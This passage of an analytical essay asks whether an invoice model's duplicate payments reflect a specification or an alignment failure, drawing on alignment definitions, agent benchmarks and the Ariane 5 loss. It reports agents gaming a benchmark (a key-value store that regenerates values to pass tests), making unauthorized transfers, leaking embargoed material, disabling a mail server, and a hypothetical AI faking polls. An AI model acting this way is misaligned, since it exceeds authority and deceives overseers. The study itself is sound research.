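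Weng and colleagues tested 60 ways in which missing constraints might cause harm. Of these, 38 worked on the running systems, and enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38. This shows that incomplete contracts are widespread and that completing them helps. It is weaker evidence about fault, because the tests concerned exploits rather than updates, and because the researchers had to reconstruct what developers should have required, which some developers would dispute.

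### A road-vehicle standard for hazards without faults

A car industry standard allows for this way of thinking. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but not a driver-assistance system that works as designed and brakes for a harmless shadow. ISO (2022), the international standards body, therefore published ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which the standard defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies".

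These insufficiencies can lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, the specification of its electronic parts, or the performance of those parts. The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and processing to understand the situation around the vehicle. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse or attacks on the vehicle's computers. It also covers work during the operation phase, when an assumption that was true at launch may become false.

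ISO 21448 partly supports the specification view, because it treats an incomplete specification as a source of danger even when nothing is broken. But it distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance. If designers require a car to detect children at dusk and its camera cannot, the car's performance is insufficient, though the requirement may be sound. The invoice model did everything the company had asked, so by analogy only the specification could be insufficient.

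### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI researchers have their own vocabulary for the gap between wishes and instructions. In 2018 Ortega and Maini, writing on DeepMind's safety blog, distinguished three senses of "specification". Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that moves a mug:

- The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, for example that the robot moves the mug in good time without breaking anything.
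- The *design specification* is what the designer actually builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness.
- The *revealed specification* is what the robot does when people use it.

*AI and safety*, a mailing-list message by the safety engineer Alexander (2018), pointed out that such gaps also occur outside machine learning and even outside software. In Rudner and Toner's example, managers who want employees to understand a subject make a yearly training session compulsory, and the employees sit through it without paying attention.

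In the invoice case, the ideal specification is that the company pays each bill once, and the design specification is the line about matching orders. The update made the revealed specification match the design specification but moved it further from the ideal one.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction to systems that act by producing text. It defines the designer's specification broadly enough to include the training data and the training method, and calls a mistake in any of it *misspecification*. For example, if a designer trains an agent by having it converse with simulated people who have quirks that real people lack, the agent may do badly with real users. Misspecification also occurs when the designer has not considered situations outside the training data. On this usage, a designer's false deployment assumption is nearly always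 a misspecification.

However, Kenton and colleagues describe the resulting agent as misaligned. They treat misspecification as a cause of misalignment, so they would not have to choose between the two labels. Their vocabulary also allows for only one designer. The invoice model has at least two, since the developer trained it and the company wrote its instruction. Saying that "the specification was wrong" therefore leaves it unclear whose specification was wrong.

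### A formal test for a consequential gap

Written instructions almost never match people's wishes exactly, so someone has to decide which gaps matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, contains a formal test. Let Π be a finite set of policies, meaning ways in which the system could behave in a fixed setting. G_S(π) is the score of policy π on the stated criterion, G_H(π) is its score on what people want, and Π_H is the set of policies that people would find acceptable. The stated criterion has a consequential defect if

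arg max G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H

This means that at least one of the policies that score highest on the stated criterion is unacceptable. A numerical difference between G_S and G_H is not enough. If G_S were twice G_H plus ten, both would rank the policies in the same order, and the difference would do no harm.

Suppose the invoice company can tolerate ten duplicate payments a month. Both scores count invoices out of 10,000.

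| Policy | Handled as instructed (G_S) | Handled as wanted (G_H) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 50 duplicates (new version) | 10,000 | 9,950 | No |
| Hold 40 and approve ten (old version) | 9,960 | 9,990 | Yes |
| Hold all 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | Yes |

The only policy with the top score is unacceptable, so the instruction fails the test. A vaguer instruction, such as "approve nothing that does not match an order", would also fail, because all three policies comply with it fully and one of them is unacceptable.

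The test identifies a possible defect but does not predict what a particular system will do. The instruction was already defective when the old model was in use, but that model did not maximize the stated score.

The paper also bounds the loss that a gap between the two scores can cause. If the scores never differ by more than ε for any policy, the policy that maximizes the stated score falls short of the best available policy by at most 2ε on what people want. The factor of two arises because the stated score may overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. In the invoice case, the scores can differ only on the 50 duplicates, so ε is 50 and the loss cannot exceed 100 invoices. The actual loss is 50. However, the bound counts invoices rather than euros, so even a loss of one invoice could be a loss of a million euros.

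The test is useful because an instruction can pass it, but the result depends on the setting. If a second program blocks every duplicate before payment, approving all 50 is acceptable and the instruction passes. If somebody switches that program off, the instruction becomes defective even though its wording hasn't changed. Defenders of the specification view would reply that the instruction should have included the condition "provided that another program blocks duplicates". Those who prefer to call this an integration failure could fairly answer that the defect is in how the instruction relates to its surroundings.

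### No list of assumptions can be complete

Critics object that nobody can write down every condition that good behavior depends on. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) develops this point for software written by AI agents. It distinguishes a *requirement gap*, between what people want and the written requirements, from a *model gap*, between the environment the designers assume and the real one. The paper argues that, in an open and changing world, nobody can in general certify that either gap is closed.

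People cannot state all their wishes in advance, partly because they discover some of them only when something goes wrong. A manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid one. Designers can always describe the environment in more detail, but no proof based on a description can show that the description includes everything relevant. Even an adequate description can go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs well on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory.

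They allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so its designers can specify the right answer for every one. A list of those answers still leaves out how fast the circuit runs and how much heat it tolerates.

So almost every specification would be defective if a good one had to be complete. The best reply is that people can state an assumption without predicting how it will fail. The clerk's assumption, a ≤ 10, covers an update, a reworded instruction and a broken link between two programs, and the manager can write it down without foreseeing any of them. The manager only has to ask what must be true for the clerk's checks to be enough, and it is not hard to see that most duplicates must reach the clerk.

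Engineers can also list only the assumptions that matter for safety and check those while the system runs. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for each consequential requirement and assumption that a program can observe, with a prepared response such as halting a release or returning to an earlier version. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly moves enforcement of a contract's permanent conditions to a control point outside the agent. The invoice company could have a program search the approved invoices for duplicates and suspend automatic payment when it finds the eleventh duplicate in a month. If duplicates arrive evenly, this would happen after about a week, and the company would have paid no more duplicates than under the old version.

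Monitoring only partly answers the objection. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same documents may have the same omissions, and they advise adding independent measurements. A company that had never thought about duplicates would neither have written down the assumption nor built a monitor for it. The specification view is therefore most plausible when it counts an omission as a defect only if the author could have found it with reasonable effort. People will sometimes disagree about whether an author was diligent enough.

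### Does the label exclude anything?

After any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have ruled it out. If that were enough to show a specification failure, every accident would count as one, and the label would not help explain any of them.

The label excludes some cases. Krentsel and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*, in which a program passes its tests but violates its written requirements even in the assumed environment. An ordinary programming error that the tests miss is one example, and better requirements would not have prevented it. DeepMind (2022) describes another exception, *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even when the designers trained the system with a correct specification. The label also should not apply when the author stated an assumption and somebody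 ignored it. If the graphics program's documentation specifies how much memory it needs and an administrator installs the new driver anyway, the specification was adequate.

The objection is harder to answer when the specification omits something no competent person would need to be told. Krentsel and colleagues discuss an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked. Krentsel and colleagues count this partly as a requirement gap, because nobody had specified that the store must keep whatever its users put in, and they admit that they hadn't thought to say so either.

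The formal test would support their view, since the stated criterion gave its highest score to something unacceptable. Yet they also think a human expert would probably have rejected the trick as contrary to common sense about what a store is for. If so, the safety of the incomplete requirement depended on who read it, and the omission alone cannot explain the failure. The invoice instruction raises the same difficulty, because the old model worked from the same line and still held 40 of the 50 duplicates.

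## The case for calling it an alignment failure

People who call the loss an alignment failure blame the new invoice model, which approved duplicates that the old one had caught using the same records. If an employee could see that the company had already paid for a purchase but paid again because the procedure said to approve whatever matched an order, few managers would accept the procedure's wording as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a system that can tell an instruction's purpose is at fault if it keeps following the instruction when the evidence shows that doing so defeats that purpose.

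Whether that fault counts as misalignment depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability, so learning more about the operator's preferences would make an assistant better but not more aligned. An assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them still counts as aligned if the operator prefers oranges.

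This does not necessarily excuse the invoice model. Christiano adds that an aligned AI also tries to clarify what the operator wants in the way the operator would want. It decides whether to ask by considering how much the decision matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. The instruction is then only one piece of evidence about what the operator wants. If the invoice model recognized a second bill and approved it because the wording allowed that, it was trying to satisfy the wording rather than the company. If it didn't recognize the second bill, or sincerely believed the company wanted both paid, it made an honest mistake.

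The verdict therefore depends on what went on inside the model, and Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. He thinks it is wrong to equate an AI's motive with the objective its makers optimized it for, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and most of what people do has other motives.

Other definitions are based on behavior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. By that standard, the new invoice model fails the company 50 times a month and the old one ten times, whatever the reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies "misalignment" to systems that work exactly as programmed but pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted. That nearly describes the invoice model, if we are willing to say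 it pursues a goal.

### Testing agents on requirements nobody stated

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested how well AI agents look beyond their instructions. In their running example, which also involves a double payment, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a retry would charge the customer again. The request rests on a false assumption that the agent could discover by reading the logs.

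Liu and colleagues use the term *outcome alignment* for the ability to infer from the instruction and the surroundings what a task really requires, and then to deliver it. In 56 of the 100 real coding sessions they first looked at, the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful later requirements from information it already had.

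The test has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. The researchers fixed five true requirements for each task in advance, and a program can check them. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39 percent of the tasks it covers none. The agent can work out the rest from the code, the records or its own experiments. A language model plays the owner, who does not know the missing requirements either. After a failed submission, the owner sees one consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new message. The agent gets up to four submissions.

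For finished work x, let rᵢ(x) be 1 if the work meets requirement i and 0 if it does not. The outcome is the product

U(x) = r₁(x) · r₂(x) · r₃(x) · r₄(x) · r₅(x)

so a single unmet requirement makes it zero. *Success* is the share of tasks where U is 1, and *Score* is the average share of requirements met. An agent that met four of the five requirements in every task would have a Score of 80 percent and a Success of zero.

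The researchers ran each model under three conditions. In the *Literal* condition, the agent received an incomplete instruction and a prompt ordering it to treat the owner's words as the complete specification. In the *Partial* condition, the agent received the same instruction, but the prompt described the owner's messages as evidence about the project. In the *Full* condition, the agent received the Partial prompt and an instruction with the complete specification.

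| Success, in percent | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
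| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |
| Four small models | none | none | none | 0 to 15.6 |

The four small models, three from the Qwen series and one from the Gemma series, could hardly do the tasks even with complete instructions, so their results are weak evidence about alignment. The other eight lost 53 to 67 points of Success when the instruction was incomplete. Treating the instruction as evidence raised the first-submission Scores of all eight by 16 to 34 points over literal execution.

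After the first submission, the eight larger models mostly fixed what the owner complained about. They met 37 to 59 percent of the reported requirements by the next submission, but at most 18 percent of the remaining ones before anyone reported them. Making three of the models write a plan before starting work didn't raise their Success.

Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed Partial episodes and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence about the true requirements. In 25 episodes, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and defended it across submissions. In 21, the agent never fixed a violation printed by a test it had run. In 11, it repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it, and in 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter. The remaining 28 were mostly breakdowns,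 such as repeatedly making the same call.

The 21 episodes with a printed violation are good evidence for the alignment view, because the agent could see the relevant fact. The ten with a mistaken owner most resemble the invoice case. But the audit provides less evidence about motives. The Partial prompt included a direction to look beyond the instruction, and many of these agents may have tried and failed to do so. Christiano would count such an agent as aligned but not very competent. Liu and colleagues themselves describe outcome alignment as an ability.

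### DeepMind's narrower usage

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
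- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid, for example, might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems, and changing a single one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" is meant broadly here. Shah and colleagues call behavior misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The model may be unable to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the surroundings. If an AI jokes about death and nobody has told it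 that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

In this usage, misalignment is a property of the system, not its deployment. It comes from either a flawed training objective or goal misgeneralization, where the system learns the wrong goal. An investigator can therefore look for misalignment by examining the model on particular inputs, but has to study the deployment to find mistakes and structural risks.

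Much of the invoice case is extrinsic in this sense. Nobody could find out from the model alone that the clerk relied on it to hold duplicates. The model might also have had no way to detect whether a second program was blocking duplicates before payment. But it could have detected from its input that an invoice was a second bill for the same purchase.

The usages give different verdicts depending on what happened inside the new version.

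| What happened in the new version | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | DeepMind's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not see the earlier bills | Aligned but uninformed | Not a fair test, because it had nothing to infer from | Mistake |
| It had the earlier bills but did not recognize the duplicate | Aligned but not competent, if it was trying to serve the company | Failure | Probably a mistake |
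| It recognized the duplicate and approved it because the instruction covered it | Misaligned, unless it believed the company wanted this | Failure | Misalignment, unless the developer would endorse the reason |

The first row does not fit the 40 duplicates that the old version caught, because both versions had the same records. To help decide between the other two rows, the company could show the new version those 40 invoices and ask whether each is a second bill. If it answers correctly, it can recognize duplicates. That would not prove that it recognized them while approving them, but a probe could help determine whether it did.

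The exception in the last cell matters because DeepMind's definition refers to the developer's intent, not the deployer's. The developer of the invoice model wanted a version that followed instructions exactly. The developer presumably did not want its customers to pay twice, but might endorse "the instruction covered it" as a reason for approving an invoice.

Shah and colleagues group risks into areas by the remedies they need, and say the areas overlap. Calling the duplicate payments a mistake would therefore not excuse anyone. A program that rejects second bills would be a "shield", a separate check on each action before it takes effect, which they list among the remedies for mistakes.

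### The system must be able to notice and act

Without a further condition, almost any machine would count as misaligned on the broad view. Jackson's elevator controller, for example, has only a sensor reading at each floor, so it cannot represent that the car stops too high once the brake has worn down. Its program also gives it nothing else to do. Calling the controller misaligned would add no information beyond the fact that the brake had worn down.

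The alignment view requires a *capacity condition*. The system must have been able to represent the mismatch from evidence it had or could easily get, and to act on that mismatch by doing something other than carrying out the instruction. A fixed control program fails this condition. The old invoice model met it for 40 duplicates a month, because it identified them and passed them to the clerk. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's Claude models met it when they broke into real systems during security tests in 2026.

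Without the condition, even flight-control software can be called aligned. A LessWrong post, *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026), argues that the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX was aligned in Christiano's sense, because it did what its designers wanted with the false sensor data it received. One reader objected that a car would then also count as an aligned system that kills people. The software seems better described as neither aligned nor misaligned. Christiano also remarks that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability.

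The post replies that engineers could have built the same function with a neural network. Using a neural network would matter only if it had another action available and could represent the possibility that the sensor was wrong. The condition depends on what a system can do, however its engineers built it.

Language models can meet the first half of the condition and still carry on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but the other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a file labeled as the 2024 version that a registry lists as the 2025 version. In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and went ahead anyway.

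A model can see a line of output without understanding it, but in a few cases there is little doubt that the model understood. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking some material as confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and still made unauthorized transfers of $500.

Smaller models show the same gap in a harmless setting. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studies agents that judge a source's results to be useless and then keep querying it. When the prompt included a stopping rule, only two of the models followed it, and only partly. When software enforced the rule for those two, stopping depended on the evidence about four times as strongly.

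These models had the option of stopping, so they seem to meet the second half of the condition, though a skeptic could say they were unable to act on what they had noticed. If a model has the evidence and a harmless alternative and still goes ahead, the reason seems to lie in the model, and it seems fair to call that an alignment failure. The case is much weaker when all we know is that a better model would have noticed.

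### Why a deployer might prefer plain obedience

A company that automates its approvals also wants to know what the system will do. If the model follows its instruction exactly, an auditor with the order book can predict every approval. A model that acts on its own interpretation of the company's purpose is harder to test, and the next version may interpret it differently.

Rejecting an invoice because it looks like a duplicate may be wrong. Some suppliers bill a large order in two installments, and the second can look like a duplicate of the first. Suppose that 50 of the company's 10,000 invoices are duplicates and 200 are legitimate second installments. A model that rejected every invoice resembling a second bill would prevent 50 wrong payments but block 200 correct ones.

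Such errors can do more damage when an agent has wide powers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for somebody else. It disabled its own mail server, not foreseeing that this would also cut off the owner's access. It could have asked the other person to change a password instead. Shah and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an AI planning a city knows most people would dislike its plan. It believes they would agree if they knew better, so it invents polls in favor of the plan and hides the complaints.

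In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, a commenter argues that obedience also makes oversight easier. A refusal to cooperate is a clear sign that something has gone wrong if a system's only job is to follow instructions, but not if it has complicated goals.

Some of the evidence for inferring intent also supports this objection. In 25 of the 100 episodes that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent failed because it had too much confidence in its own judgment and preferred its own rule to the project's. A deployer can also order literal behavior outright, as the Literal prompt did when it told agents to leave unmet requirements alone even if fixing them would improve the project. It would be odd to call an agent misaligned for complying. The invoice company never gave such an order, though the developer may have trained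 the new version to be literal because it believed most customers want exact obedience. Christiano's definition has a single operator and leaves open whose wishes should prevail if the developer and the company disagree.

Separating purpose from permission can reduce the conflict. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, advises users to state which data an agent may access, what it may do and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer those limits from the goal. An agent could respect such limits and still do less than the instruction allows when evidence about the purpose gives it a reason to. The invoice model does this when it holds a payment. The agent that disabled its mail server, by contrast, went beyond what anyone had authorized. Holding a payment may harm a supplier who is waiting for the money, but doing less is usually easier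 to undo than doing more.

### Stopping to ask

Defenders of the alignment view reply that the model can hold a suspicious invoice and ask about it, rather than pay or reject it. The old version did this when it passed duplicates to the clerk.

Christiano's considerations translate into a simple rule. If p is the probability that an invoice is a duplicate, L the loss from paying it and c the cost of having somebody look, the model should ask when

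p · L > c

If paying a duplicate invoice loses 1,000 euros and checking a held one takes five euros' worth of the clerk's time, the model should hold any invoice with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being a duplicate. In practice the threshold should probably be higher, because a clerk with too many held invoices will start to rush.

The model can also investigate before it asks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the term *investigated non-action* for cases where an agent gathers the relevant evidence, then does not act if a necessary condition is unmet. The invoice model would check whether the company had already paid for the order, then hold the invoice with a note on its findings. That would let most second installments through.

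It is less clear that current models can do this reliably. *AgentAbstain* counts a pair of tasks as passed only if the agent acts in one and refuses or asks in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Tasks with conflicting evidence were the hardest, at 28 percent. Newer models have appeared since, but being better at the tasks may not be enough, because within each model, success on the "act" half of a pair did not make success on the other half more likely.

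Models also miss opportunities to ask questions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on complete tasks and on versions with missing or conflicting requirements. The agents were free to ask questions. In one simulated science environment, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded with the complete version and failed with the altered one in 62 pairs of runs. It asked no questions in 59 of those failures.

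Telling a model to ask more does not solve this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to ask for clarification, did so for 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84 percent of all cases. But those instructions were vague as written, while the invoice instruction is clear and only the records suggest a problem.

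Asking also requires somebody who knows the answer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the simulated owner often could not help, and was instructed to reply "I do not know" to questions beyond the owner's knowledge and send the agent back to the project. The shop owner who wanted failed payments retried would have said yes if asked whether to retry them. The useful question was whether a customer should pay twice, and the agent would have had to read the logs before it could ask that.

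## Was anything broken? Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

In the invoice example, the model changed while the clerk's procedure stayed the same. It is less obvious what to call a part that stays unchanged while its setting changes. Two well-documented cases of reused software raise this question. Ariane 5's guidance software had worked on Ariane 4. The Therac-25's software shared an error with the software of an earlier machine, whose hardware had kept that error from hurting anyone.

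### How Ariane 5 was lost

Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's motion.

Each unit, called an inertial reference system, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and velocity. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swiveling the engine nozzles. The two units had identical hardware and software, and one ran alongside the other as a backup. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

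Before a launch, such a unit must determine which way is down and which is north. This alignment function assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it still ran for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, so that controllers who halted the countdown in its last seconds could resume without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function after lift-off, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

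On Ariane 5 the function was therefore due to run for the first 40 seconds of flight. It computed a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer. The value was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer, so the conversion failed with an *operand error*.

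The designers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail, and protected four of them. Protecting all seven would have conflicted with the computer's maximum workload target of 80 percent. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to this decision.

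The unit's specification required it to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down the processor. The designers had in mind random hardware faults, in which one unit breaks and the other takes over. But the backup was running the same software on the same flight and had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system blew up the rest.

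In the formula K, S ⊢ R, two statements in K were false. The first was that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits, which was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The second was that when one unit stops, the other still works. Suppose that each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of a random hardware failure during a flight. If the failures are independent, both units fail on only one flight in a million. But an error in their shared software stops both at once, and would stop any number of identical units. The second statement was therefore never true of software errors, but no Ariane 4 flight had tested it. Only the first statement can count as one that became false solely because the setting changed.

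### Did any part depart from its specification?

| Step | Did the part do what its specification required? |
|---|---|
| The alignment function kept running after lift-off | Yes, under a requirement carried over from Ariane 4 |
| The conversion of the horizontal bias failed | The specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so it did not demand a larger range |
| Both units shut down | Yes |
| The main computer steered by diagnostic data | Unclear, but the rocket had already lost its guidance |
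| The self-destruct system fired | Yes |

Lions and the rest of the board still attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the software, and added that the reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis. Yet they also wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it" and that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units. These statements are compatible if the specification counts as part of the software's design. The project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The specification also omitted the limits that resulted from how the programmers had written the software. The board thought that if it had included them, somebody could have seen that the new trajectory exceeded them.

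The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers could have done this by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. They could also have done it in the simulations of the complete flight. The planners first meant to include the real units in those simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes. They reasoned that the units had already passed their own tests, that the electronics could not produce precise enough test signals, and that only a model could imitate every kind of failure. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but considered it risky to assume that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

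The board made 14 recommendations. Some were to change the software so that it switches off the alignment function at lift-off, runs only what the flight needs, and never lets a sensor stop sending its best estimate. Others were to put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, test the complete system with as much real equipment as possible, and find every unstated assumption in the flight software about the values it receives. The board also wanted clearer authority among the partners. Several of these steps could have saved the rocket, so we can't tell from the list which of the three names is right.

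### The dispute over the cause

Seven months after the accident, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, went through the usual suspects and dismissed them one by one. They did not think it was incompetence, bad management, a design error, an implementation error or, really, a testing error. The analysis showing that the horizontal bias could not overflow had been right for Ariane 4, and engineers who have proved that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it. Jézéquel and Meyer called the accident a "reuse specification error". The project had reused a module that carried no precise statement of the conditions it needed. They wanted the conversion routine to begin with the condition

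horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

as a contract between parts would. Any competent reviewer would then have compared the condition with the new trajectory, and the project would "probably" have avoided the crash. Meyer's company develops Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for such conditions.

Jézéquel and Meyer give the original analysis more credit than the Lions board did. The board reported no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze the unprotected variables, and said that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The belief that the horizontal bias would stay within range was true of Ariane 4, but the designers may not have had good grounds for it. A proper proof would have listed Ariane 4's trajectory among its premises, and an engineer reusing the code could have noticed that this premise no longer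 held.

Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, doubted in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that a written condition would have helped. For it to help, the programmer would have had to write it correctly, and a reviewer with the right expertise would have had to read it and check it against the right data. The condition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed is not written correctly. It applies to an integer, but the error occurred when the software converted a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would not have fitted either.

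Garlington's more serious objection is that the supplier's reviewers did not have the trajectory, because the partners had deliberately left it out. People who had agreed that the trajectory didn't matter would probably not have spent much time on a condition that depended on it. A test of the complete system would have exposed the problem without any contract.

In a letter to Meyer (1997), Garlington also disputed the claim that the software had not handled the error. As Garlington read the board's report, a higher-level routine had handled it by deliberately shutting the unit down. An investigator who analyzed the code, quoted in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, similarly says that the overflow only set a flag, which later logic treated as a sign of broken hardware. That makes the second false assumption, about the healthy backup, at least as important as the first.

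Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language used for the unit's software, replied online that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, so the accident was no argument for Eiffel. Jézéquel conceded that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but he thought it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new. He called the Ariane 4 unit "perfectly valid". By then, both sides accepted that an assumption had been true of Ariane 4 and false of Ariane 5, and they were arguing about which practice would have revealed the mismatch.

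Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, had already argued, by contrast, that the software engineers made no design error. Le Lann, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, put the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay. The engineers' conversion procedure was correct for the specification they had. How large the horizontal bias can become depends on how fast the rocket flies, which is a question of physics that programmers could not settle. If the engineers had built the same conversion, with the same limit, into a chip, the rocket would have crashed in the same way, and the board would presumably have blamed a hardware design error. Le Lann concluded that the faults lay in system engineering, because the project had not worked out what Ariane 5 required of its computers or how large their variables had to be.

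Le Lann later attributed the failure to a single omission in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*. Nobody had specified that Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function after lift-off, and only an engineer who knew the new rocket's technology could have done so. The title refers to an imaginary rocket halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, the only kind for which the on-board software would have been right. The next two Ariane 5 flights had the function switched off after lift-off.

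The example of the chip is a good argument against blaming the accident on software as such. The claim that the accident had a single cause is weaker. Either switching off the function or protecting the conversion would have saved the rocket, and the first cause is not the only one just because it came first. The diagnoses also tend to match what their authors recommend. Jézéquel and Meyer promote contracts, while Le Lann had developed a proof-based method of system engineering.

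Whether the unit was faulty depends on which feature we mean. Its 16-bit limit was adequate on Ariane 4 and became a problem only when someone chose the unit for a faster rocket without checking the limit, so the fault seems to lie in that choice rather than in the unit. But the rule that any software error must shut down the processor was a weakness on both rockets.

### The Therac-25: an error that hardware had hidden

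Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25 to treat cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and government files.

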